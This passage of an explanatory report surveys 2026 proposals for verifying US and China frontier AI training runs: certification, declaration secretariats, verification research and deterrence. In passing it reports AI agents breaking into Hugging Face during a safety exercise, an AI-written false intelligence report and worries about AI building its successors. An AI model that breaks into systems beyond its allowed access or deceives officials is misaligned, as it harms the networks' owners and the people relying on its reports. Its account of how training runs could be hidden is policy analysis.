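Even if every civilian regulator were certified, the agency's checks would not cover military projects. The EU's AI Act exempts systems made solely for military, defence or national-security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exemptions across its sample, with the exempt systems often governed by unpublished rules instead. A government could therefore keep its certificate while its armed forces trained a model that no civilian regulator was allowed to see. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would close this gap in principle, but it would require the slow military negotiations that Trager and colleagues hoped to avoid.

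### Can a state certify itself into compliance?

A government that wants its companies to outcompete foreign rivals has reason to supervise them leniently. It could copy the international standards into law, hire a few inspectors and approve every training run. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, identify this as a common way for certification to fail, because the certificate does not reflect actual practice. They studied certificates for AI systems, people and organisations, but governments have at least as much opportunity to comply only on paper.

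Supporters can reply that a good certifier judges results as well as laws. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, scores countries on 11 practical outcomes. It publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks then treat those countries with caution. Many countries fall short in these assessments. Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance* reported that, according to a 2025 FATF update, nearly 70 per cent of the jurisdictions assessed had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing.

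That figure shows that auditors can expose poor enforcement, but that countries often don't fix it afterwards. Few of the countries concerned face penalties. In 2025 the FATF's black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. An AI agency would face greater pressure to be lenient, since a finding against the United States would oblige other members to stop buying American AI products.

Auditors would also have less evidence for judging a regulator of training runs than a regulator of banks. Banks handle millions of transactions, so an auditor can sample cases and estimate how often a regulator misses crimes. A country might have only a handful of very large training runs in a year, and a single hidden one could defeat the agreement. A good review of last year's procedures would be weak evidence that the regulator hadn't missed such a run or agreed to ignore it. Belfield's random audits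 of data centres would help, because they check the regulator's reports against the machines, but they would also bring back some of the foreign inspection that certification was meant to avoid.

### When China makes its own chips

Withholding chips works only on a country that cannot get them elsewhere. Belfield answered this objection in 2024 by arguing that smuggling was small and that Chinese self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". Many steps in making advanced chips depended on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. He also argued that stockpiling would not solve the problem for a country, because chips soon fall behind newer ones.

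His estimate looks less reliable now, because Huawei sells Chinese-made AI chips in large numbers and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's in 2025. But Chinese manufacturers still lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which the Netherlands does not let its producer sell to China. This limits the number and quality of chips they can make, so access to foreign chips still has some value.

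The United States already denies China its best chips, however, so it cannot threaten to cut off those sales and could only offer to resume them. Belfield presents the Secure Chips Agreement as such an offer, because China could regain access by accepting checks. Washington would have to be willing to honour the offer, and its November rules on chips in data centres abroad suggest that it would not be.

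Import bans would apply regardless of who makes the chips. Chinese companies could sell AI products in certified countries only if their government passed certification, however good Huawei's hardware became. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Anyone can download a model once a Chinese company has published its weights, and customs officers cannot tell whether a car part was designed with it.

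The chip agreement would keep most of its force over countries that neither make advanced chips nor have a ready substitute for American ones. Its force would weaken even there if China began exporting advanced chips in large numbers, because a Gulf state that failed its assessment could then buy from Huawei and train its model without a certificate.

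## The case for a limited body that checks declarations

A more limited body would only check whether governments' declarations about their training runs are accurate. It would not police a ban, as MIRI's body would, or judge whole systems of regulation, as the certifier would. Its supporters want rivals to begin with a few narrow claims that outsiders can check. They also want governments to develop the means of checking now, before anyone needs a stricter agreement.

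Those who favor a limited body expect Washington and Beijing to agree to little. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, doubted that the two could yet reach binding agreements "with real teeth". It recommended that they improve AI safety separately and in parallel, which requires no inspectors. A body that checks declarations would require more, because each government would have to give evidence to the other, but neither would have to stop training.

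### Daley's model agreement

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, described such a body in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Under his model agreement, the United States and China would declare in advance every training run on covered chips above an agreed compute threshold, for which he gives no figure. A run above the threshold would be legal only if its government had declared it and allowed monitoring. Daley uses the agreement to think through the difficulties and does not expect negotiators to adopt it as it stands.

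Each country would pass laws requiring its AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, in which any later change leaves a trace. One common method adds to each entry a short code calculated from all the earlier entries, so altering one entry makes every later code wrong. This method exposes changes to a record but not entries that were false from the start, so someone has to compare the records with other evidence.

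A technical secretariat jointly controlled by the two governments would check the declarations. It would receive specified parts of the records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat would request managed access, a visit under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley suggests escalating consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other country's market.

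Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a Chinese company declares a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 40,000 chips as fast as the H100. At 40 per cent of full speed, the run should take about 145 days. If the records show all the chips training for 200 days, either they worked less efficiently than expected or the run was larger than declared, and the secretariat asks the company which. Suppose also that sales records show an American cloud company bought 10,000 more chips than its declared data centres contain. These chips would need about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives the secretariat time to ask questions and arrange a visit, but 100,000 such chips would need only about four weeks.

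Daley points out that if a body discovers a run after the developer has trained and copied the model, it provides information but no warning. He therefore wants chips to report on their use during training, through cryptographically signed statements called attestations, and he wants a rapid procedure for challenges. But he sets no deadlines and does not explain what happens if the two governments disagree about whether the secretariat should request access.

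In practice, an agreement would also need the cooperation of other countries that host chips. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A secretariat with access only to sites in the United States and China could not have checked a declaration of that run.

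### Why warning is easier to accept than a cap

A cap would require each side to give up models it might want. Under Daley's agreement, both sides would continue to develop AI and give up only the ability to surprise each other. Each would also be safer from surprise, which matters because a government that learns late of a rival's breakthrough may have to respond in a hurry, for example by taking over commercial data centres or starting a huge training run before its safety tests are ready.

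Daley considers the exchange plausible if both governments expect AI development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the downsides of an emergency response to a surprise would outweigh the benefits of secrecy.

A leading state would refuse to declare a training run if it thought its lead could become permanent. Suppose an American company believes it is six months from a model that can do most AI research by itself, and that no rival could ever catch up afterwards. Declaring the run would give China six months to steal the weights, sabotage the data centre or put all its own chips into a competing run. The US government would have good reason to keep the run secret, while the Chinese government would welcome the warning. Daley accepts this, writing that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

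It is hard to tell whether the condition holds now. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead over China at about eight months. It also cites an estimate that training becomes at least ten times more efficient each year, much faster than the threefold improvement MIRI assumed. It concludes that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread widely. If so, any lead would be temporary, and warning would be useful. But the leading companies hope to automate AI research within a few years, and the first to succeed might widen its lead.

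The institute also wants the United States to extend its lead, in the best case to more than two years. It recommends tightening controls on chips and chip-making machines, stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, and protecting the weights of those models from theft. It expects a longer lead to give Washington more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. By Daley's reasoning, that lead could also give Washington less reason to negotiate. Trump said in September that a country a year or more ahead does not open its work to its rival, which suggests that he already thinks this way.

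Bessent has been more favourable to mutual warning. War on the Rocks quoted him calling "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers "very important". This is closer to Daley's idea than to a cap.

### Why the two sides might still fail to agree

Governments that want warning may still disagree about how much checking is enough. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not seismologists' estimates. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required inspectors.

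Daley expects the same dispute over AI, and argues mainly that solving one verification problem can make another worse. A government that fears espionage will limit what inspectors see. This leaves doubt about its compliance, which opponents of the agreement in the other country can use to demand more intrusive inspections, and these increase the fear of espionage. Better software may speed up the cycle, because a program that can detect a hidden training run may also reveal, from the same data, a laboratory's schedule or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. A government must also consider what a rival might learn from stored records using software available ten years from now.

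Daley hopes to slow this cycle but doubts that anyone can stop it. He wants channels that reveal as little as possible beyond the answer to the agreed question and that let the inspected country check what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on. He calls this filterability and admits that nobody has shown it works against a hostile state.

He also wants experts to test claims about cheating before politicians use them. Otherwise, an opponent can present every imaginable trick as proof that the agreement is worthless. The experts would agree on the methods of attack in advance, disclose who pays them and publish how uncertain their results are. A panel that both sides trusted would test secret methods and release only its conclusions.

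Scientists prepared for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in this way. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the treaty's verification system. AI changes too quickly for two decades of preparation, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, which could start unofficially.

Daley treats training compute as a useful near-term indicator that the parties would have to revise as the technology changed, because models can also gain abilities through inference, without a new training run for their developers to declare.

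### From broad goals to checkable claims

Daley's plan includes an international secretariat. Most of the other 2026 proposals describe verification methods without specifying who would use them. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together, published one of these, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its twelve American, Chinese and European authors include Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, Wang Dong of Peking University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. They want to prepare for more capable AI systems, which may need more ambitious controls than governments would accept today.

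Shih and colleagues examine how governments can turn their goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, no inspector could test Xi's call to keep AI under human control as it stands, but it could lead to narrower claims. A company might claim that it carried out no undeclared run above 10²⁶ FLOP in the last quarter, or that a person approved every change its AI systems made to the code that trains their successors. Chip records would help to check the first claim, and checking the second would require records of the company's decisions. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a developer of verification tools, takes a similar approach, in which the parties define a narrow set of claims and keep everything else private.

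Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to verify a claim: oversight, proof and infrastructure. Other proposals suggest what each could involve. Oversight could mean having outside experts examine a company's work in person. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published in August, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes that cryptography already lets a developer prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Infrastructure could include power meters in a data centre that help to show whether its chips are training a model. A proof covers only the computations a company submits, so a rival would still want people or sensors to look for any it left out.

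Both countries would have to trust the tools. A Chinese official might distrust an American chip that reports its own use, and an American official might distrust a Chinese power meter. Shih and colleagues therefore also consider how to do verification research that both sides trust. They say some methods are more mature than others. They expect that the two countries will need more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and people in the industry, before they can settle on practical arrangements. The paper studies methods and does not propose a new organisation.

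*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, had already examined whether joint work of this kind would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. It concluded that verification might be a suitable subject for cooperation. Engineers can test a power meter or a cryptographic method on a small cluster with a public model, so neither side has to reveal its best work.

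The Chinese contributions show that some scholars in both countries take verification seriously, but they do not commit the Chinese government.

### What the companies and their employees asked for

AI companies, like governments, do not want to slow down alone. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might soon design and build their own successors with little human help. It said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

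Anthropic would slow down or pause only if other leading developers did the same under conditions that outsiders could verify, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*. Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) reported that the company planned to discuss the question with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies. Anthropic was asking for a way to verify a pause and had not yet designed a body to do so.

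Anthropic's conditional promise does not require it to do anything until such a method exists. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A commercial motive would be a reason to treat the company's warning with caution, but it would not affect whether governments could verify a pause.

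Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did propose a public authority in a separate essay that June, but it would be a national agency with powers over domestic developers. Qualified outsiders would have to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration. The United States would then have the kind of regulator that Trager and colleagues want an international agency to certify.

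In an open letter of 28 July called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The governance tools could include an inspectorate, but the Institute for Progress found the request general enough to cover many different policies. The institute also criticised the signatories for giving no specific evidence that automated AI research was near, that it was dangerous or that pacing was the right response.

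The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, wanted the United States and China to explore pacing at their September meeting, and wanted Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement afterwards. Instead, the leaders set up the dialogue and the incident channel.

Amodei took up the employees' phrase on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies take in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that there be global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it, the Indian news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

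Evaluators inside a company might learn things that satellites and power meters can't reveal, such as its plans for the next training run. But they would not be an international body, and the Chinese government would have little reason to rely on people American companies had let into their offices. Even cooperation between American companies has proved difficult. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Unreleased models are more sensitive than public ones, and they matter more to a verifier.

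### The Institute for Progress's research programme

The most detailed plan for building the tools comes from the Institute for Progress, whose August report makes 23 recommendations. Its authors also presented them in a two-part blog post. In the second part, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they looked for measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research proved less dangerous than feared. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they want governments to be able to choose it.

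The institute argues that governments could reach a reliable agreement today only through intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or closing data centres. Better tools would allow them to limit only the most dangerous work. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* found in 2025 that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances in technology, though some would need major investment.

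To speed up the work, the institute would create an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium would decide what to verify and by when, fund technical teams, and tell American diplomats what was possible. It would also obtain hardware from companies for shared test sites. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions.

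The consortium would offer small prizes for well-defined problems, such as recognising a training run from power and temperature readings while the operator tries to disguise it. Another could reward speeding up cryptographic proofs, which are still too slow for the largest models. The ZPrize competitions are an encouraging precedent, having paid more than $4 million for speeding up this kind of cryptography. Average improvements ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, with one category reaching 150 times.

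A larger contest would imitate a treaty between rivals. Each team would receive a cluster that uses less than one megawatt and would sign practice agreements with the other teams, such as an agreement to run only inference. Teams could win money by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one. The institute concedes that contestants could not match a major intelligence service. It also warns that some promises may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as a promise to use a training method only to make models safer.

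The consortium would next combine the successful tools in a pilot data centre, where American intelligence agencies would try to deceive the tools. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would pay for further prototypes. DARPA did similar work in Project Vela, which aimed to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban.

All these tools work only at sites the verifier knows about. The institute therefore wants American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips and how they use them. Governments might also have to rely mainly on intelligence if they wanted an agreement before the tools were ready.

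The consortium would be an American organisation that develops tools and has no power to inspect anyone. The institute acknowledges that the US government's involvement might make other governments trust the results less. Ideally, those governments would take part in the research or at least observe it, but the institute considers speed more important. Putting speed first could cause delays later, because China might reject a finished American system however well it worked, and engineers from both countries would then have to repeat much of the testing together.

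The institute does want some foreign involvement. It recommends that the international network of national AI institutes, which covers nine countries and the European Union, work on verification with non-members such as China. It also suggests that the United States use its new dialogue with China to discuss which tools each side would use, and whether the two would check each other or ask a third party to do it. Daley's joint secretariat is one possible answer. Even once the tools worked, neither government would have to accept any such arrangement, and sceptics suspect that research could become a way to put off an agreement.

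## The case against creating such a body

Most American critics of a verification body favour some form of dialogue with Beijing. They object to negotiated limits, without which the body would have little to check, because they fear that limits would give up an American lead. Many Chinese critics fear instead that limits would make that lead permanent.

### Unequal compliance

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that an agreement would slow the United States and leave China free to continue. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies.

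Opponents of such a body argue that if the United States and China both promised to limit training runs, only the American government would face pressure at home to keep its promise. If an American company secretly exceeded a limit that Congress had written into law, an employee could alert the press, prosecutors could charge the managers, and a judge could stop the run. In China, the Communist Party stands above the courts and could tell a company to carry on.

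This difference between the legal systems is well documented, but the claim that Beijing "intends to cheat" is an interpretation. Dodge and Hochberg support it with China's conduct under trade agreements, Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty, and Soviet breaches of nuclear agreements. Better inspectors would not have helped in the German case, because the other powers knew about the breaches and lacked the will to respond. The Soviet record is more relevant, since it shows that a closed state can sign an arms agreement and break it. The evidence about China's own conduct is disputed. The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) reported that Trump has accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon in 2020, which China denies.

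Critics also disagree about what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg think China strongly favours AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, writes that Beijing views arms control "with extreme skepticism". McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank. China's nuclear policy supports his view. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia, yet it refuses to join talks on limiting them. Both accounts could be true if Beijing likes vague declarations but dislikes inspections. Still, the disagreement is a reason to doubt critics' claims about China's intentions.

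Dodge and Hochberg also call verification almost impossible against an adversary. They note that the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change in anything an inspector could count. (According to a closing note, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.) This is a good argument against rules on how people use models, but a weaker one against limits on chips or training runs, because an inspector can count chips and measure electricity whatever the model is writing.

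The two critics want the United States to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and expertise instead. This policy also requires someone to track chips, and they admit that people evade the current controls. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of tender documents found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Export controls can still work despite some evasion because they only need to slow China down, whereas one hidden site could cause a ban on large training runs to fail.

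Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, see such distrust as the reason for having inspectors. Their answer works only if inspectors can gather evidence in China without relying on Chinese courts or whistleblowers. American compliance would not be automatic either. For example, the 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds.

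### From talks to binding limits

Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed the prospect of talks on AI but warned against signing anything. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that a conversation about risks can gradually turn into a framework with "binding commitments" and metrics, because officials at a summit want something to announce. American companies would then accept limits while competitors used the time to catch up. The institute was especially uneasy about Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's role because it thinks a treasury department should not set technical standards for AI safety.

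Two historical cases support the warning. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. By the time Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and began to build without limits, the other navies had spent a decade planning around the treaty. The Soviet Union remained a party to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

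Neither agreement had an inspectorate. The Soviet case shows the danger of limits that nobody checks, which supports creating a verification body if inspectors could detect violations. The Japanese case is harder to answer because Japan left openly, and inspection cannot stop a country from leaving. But the treaty only partly caused American weakness at sea, since Congress did not authorise a fleet of the permitted size until 1934.

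The R Street Institute argues that inspectors could not verify limits on AI because AI has no measure equivalent to naval tonnage. It notes that a model's number of parameters, or weights, is a poor guide to its capability. The main proposals instead measure compute, which is a better but imperfect guide. The institute's stronger argument is that permitted research looks just like forbidden research. This is a serious problem for MIRI's limits on research, but a smaller one for counting chips.

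The institute cites the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington as a model of talks without arms control. But the two governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than two months after agreeing on the hotline in 1963. Talks did lead to limits in that case, and the United States stayed ahead in nuclear weapons for years afterwards.

### Pressure first, agreement later

McGuire wants an agreement on AI safety eventually, but he thinks the United States should first weaken China's position. He estimates that China is eight months behind. He thinks China believes it can catch up and would therefore either refuse any limit that prevented this or accept the limit and break it.

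He would close the gaps in American export controls that let Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle chips and obtain the tools to make them. He expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as American firms have, so he thinks stricter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then fear American AI enough to accept modest limits on both countries, and would comply with them because it would expect superior American models to detect any violation. Until then, talks would cover only safety, not export controls.

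The first part of this plan rests on estimates that other analysts can check. The prediction that a wider gap would lead Chinese leaders to negotiate is a guess about their psychology. They could also respond by spending more on their own chips. Cold War history gives the prediction mixed support. McGuire observes that nuclear talks produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States had many more warheads. But the first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

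The law professor Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also favours pressure but expects China to reject any deal that puts it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China, then drop the threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries pace their AI development. McGuire thinks the United States needs a larger lead before it negotiates seriously, even though that lead could make Washington less willing to negotiate.

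### The Senate and the missing technology

Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024. They interviewed leading arms-control negotiators for an analysis called *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie Harris called a treaty "a non-starter" on Liron Shapira's podcast because the Senate would have to ratify it.

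The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and the United States is one of nine countries whose failure to ratify has kept the treaty from formally taking effect, as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* explains. Foreign legislatures can also block a treaty. The Senate approved START II, a treaty to cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 1996, but resistance in the Russian parliament kept it from taking effect, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace*.

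An AI treaty would start with little support. In May, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, saw "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" even for formal talks with China on AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Opinion in Congress does not strictly follow party lines, though. Semafor quoted Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, who was open to a channel with China but wanted to see the details.

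A president has other ways to make an agreement. Congress can approve one by a simple majority in each house, as it did with the 1972 limits on missiles. A president can also make a political commitment without a vote, as Barack Obama did with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. International inspectors checked that deal, so inspection does not depend on a Senate vote. But Trump abandoned it in 2018, and China might not open its data centres in return for a promise that the next president could drop. Congress would probably also have to pass a law before foreign inspectors could enter a private American data centre without the owner's consent.

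Even a provisional arrangement can accomplish something. The test-ban treaty has not taken effect, but its monitoring system already operates, and the Arms Control Association considers it more effective than the negotiators had expected. However, its stations mostly monitor from a distance. A body for AI compute would need on-site access, and the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it takes effect.

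The brothers' other objection is technical. They expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after a disaster they call an "AI Chernobyl", such as a month-long power cut that kills two million people. Trump would need to know that China had stopped, and Jeremie Harris told Shapira that the technology to confirm this with confidence does not yet exist. Engineers can test this claim because it concerns the tools, not China's motives. The Institute for Progress similarly thinks that reliable checks would be very intrusive today.

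The Harris brothers conclude that the United States should prepare its enforcement tools before the crisis, so they oppose waiting for a treaty, not verification itself. Jeremie Harris had sounded more open to a treaty in July, when he said it was starting to feel as if one with China was "going to have to be on the table" (quoted in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*).

### Chinese objections

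Chinese distrust shaped the first official U.S.-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Seth Center, who led the American delegation, called his counterparts courteous but said they had sought geopolitical advantage. These accounts are mostly American, and a Chinese diplomat could reply that the United States had cut off China's supply of chips and then asked for China's help with safety.

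Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power, according to Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment. In *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, he links this attitude to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for restrictions as "a trap".

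Chinese statements express the same concern more diplomatically. In July 2026, Xi called for human control of AI but opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above others'. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Amodei's September essay seemed to confirm the suspicion by calling for both a slower pace and a block on sales of chip-making equipment to China. State media denounced his proposal as a ploy to delay China, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

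Whether limits would freeze the American lead depends on what they limit. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China has access to one-seventh as much computing power as the United States. If both countries agreed to add no more chips, the ratio would stay at seven to one, and the Chinese objection would be correct. If they instead agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that companies in both countries could manage, American companies could no longer use their extra chips for a larger run. China would gain ground, and the American objection would be the stronger one, though the United States would still have better existing models and more chips for inference. Negotiators could look for a mixture of limits that neither side regards as a defeat, but any choice would favor one side to some degree.

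Some in China also fear that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain technical secrets, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. The fear is reasonable, because a record of how a model failed a test can reveal how its developer trained it. American officials have the same fear about Chinese inspectors.

Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, argues in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. The research group Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year. Center says that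 more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, that having capable models of its own has made China more confident, and that its leaders speak more openly about safety.

Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Hindustan Times before the September summit that he was "not that optimistic" about anything beyond a statement of principles. He thought each country might act on its own and perhaps share more information. He added that concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis".

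### Talking without limits

The most modest alternative is an exchange between experts. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that the two countries compare technical practices on shared risks, such as cyberattacks and unreliable models, without negotiating anything. The exchange would exclude export controls and access to American models, and would include technical experts as well as senior officials to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Scott Singer (2026) agrees that a comprehensive deal may be too ambitious, but warns that rules limited to what the two sides can agree on today could become obsolete as the technology changes.

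In an emergency, a channel for the US and China to report AI incidents to each other would be more useful than a verification body. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If an agent entered a foreign government's network this way, it could look like a deliberate attack, and a quick call might prevent retaliation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to handle the reports.

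Neither China nor the United States is well prepared for this. China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models, and the American evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Secrecy could be a greater obstacle. Citing China's conduct during COVID-19, Trivium China suggests that Beijing might respond to a major incident by shutting outsiders out instead of sharing what happened.

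Confidence-building measures have a long record, according to War on the Rocks. American leaders used the hotline to Moscow to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and Obama used it in 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the US election. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea reduced the risk of crises between the American and Soviet navies. Such measures can address dangers that even a perfect count of chips would not reveal, such as the false intelligence report, written by AI, that War on the Rocks says nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026.

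These measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. A government that relies on voluntary reports learns of a secret training run only if the other side reports it or its own spies find it.

People who want more than talks disagree about whether the leaders could have gone further at the September summit. McGuire said the results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA. Jeffrey Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, warned that people might remember the summit as "a fatal blunder". Days before the summit, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union proposed that the UN consider a body to set standards and verify compliance, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.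 The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reported that neither the United States nor China signed.

### Intelligence and deterrence

Under deterrence, countries would rely on threats instead of their rivals' promises. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power would use its intelligence agencies to watch the others' AI projects. If one appeared close to building an AI that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through covert action or cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by striking data centres. Since every power would expect this response, none would have much reason to try. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the strategy, suggests that voluntary pauses by companies are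 too weak to end the race because governments see AI as a route to military dominance.

Countries could instead deter each other's training runs by threatening to attack data centers. This would require no treaty, inspectors or Senate vote, and China could not veto American satellite surveillance. But the threat works only if each side can tell what the other is doing. Suppose Chinese intelligence finds 100,000 chips running at full power in Texas. The company says it is using them to answer customers' questions, but China suspects a training run that would give the United States a decisive lead. With no agreed way to settle the matter, China must either accept the company's word or attack American territory before the company can finish the run and copy the weights elsewhere. Inspectors could give China evidence of how the chips were being used before it decided.

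## Can inspectors find the chips?

Inspectors can give governments evidence only about chips they know of, so a verification body would need an inventory of covered chips, listing how many exist, who owns them and which building each one is in. The largest data centres are hard to hide, but a much smaller site may be big enough to break an agreement.

### How many chips a secret run needs

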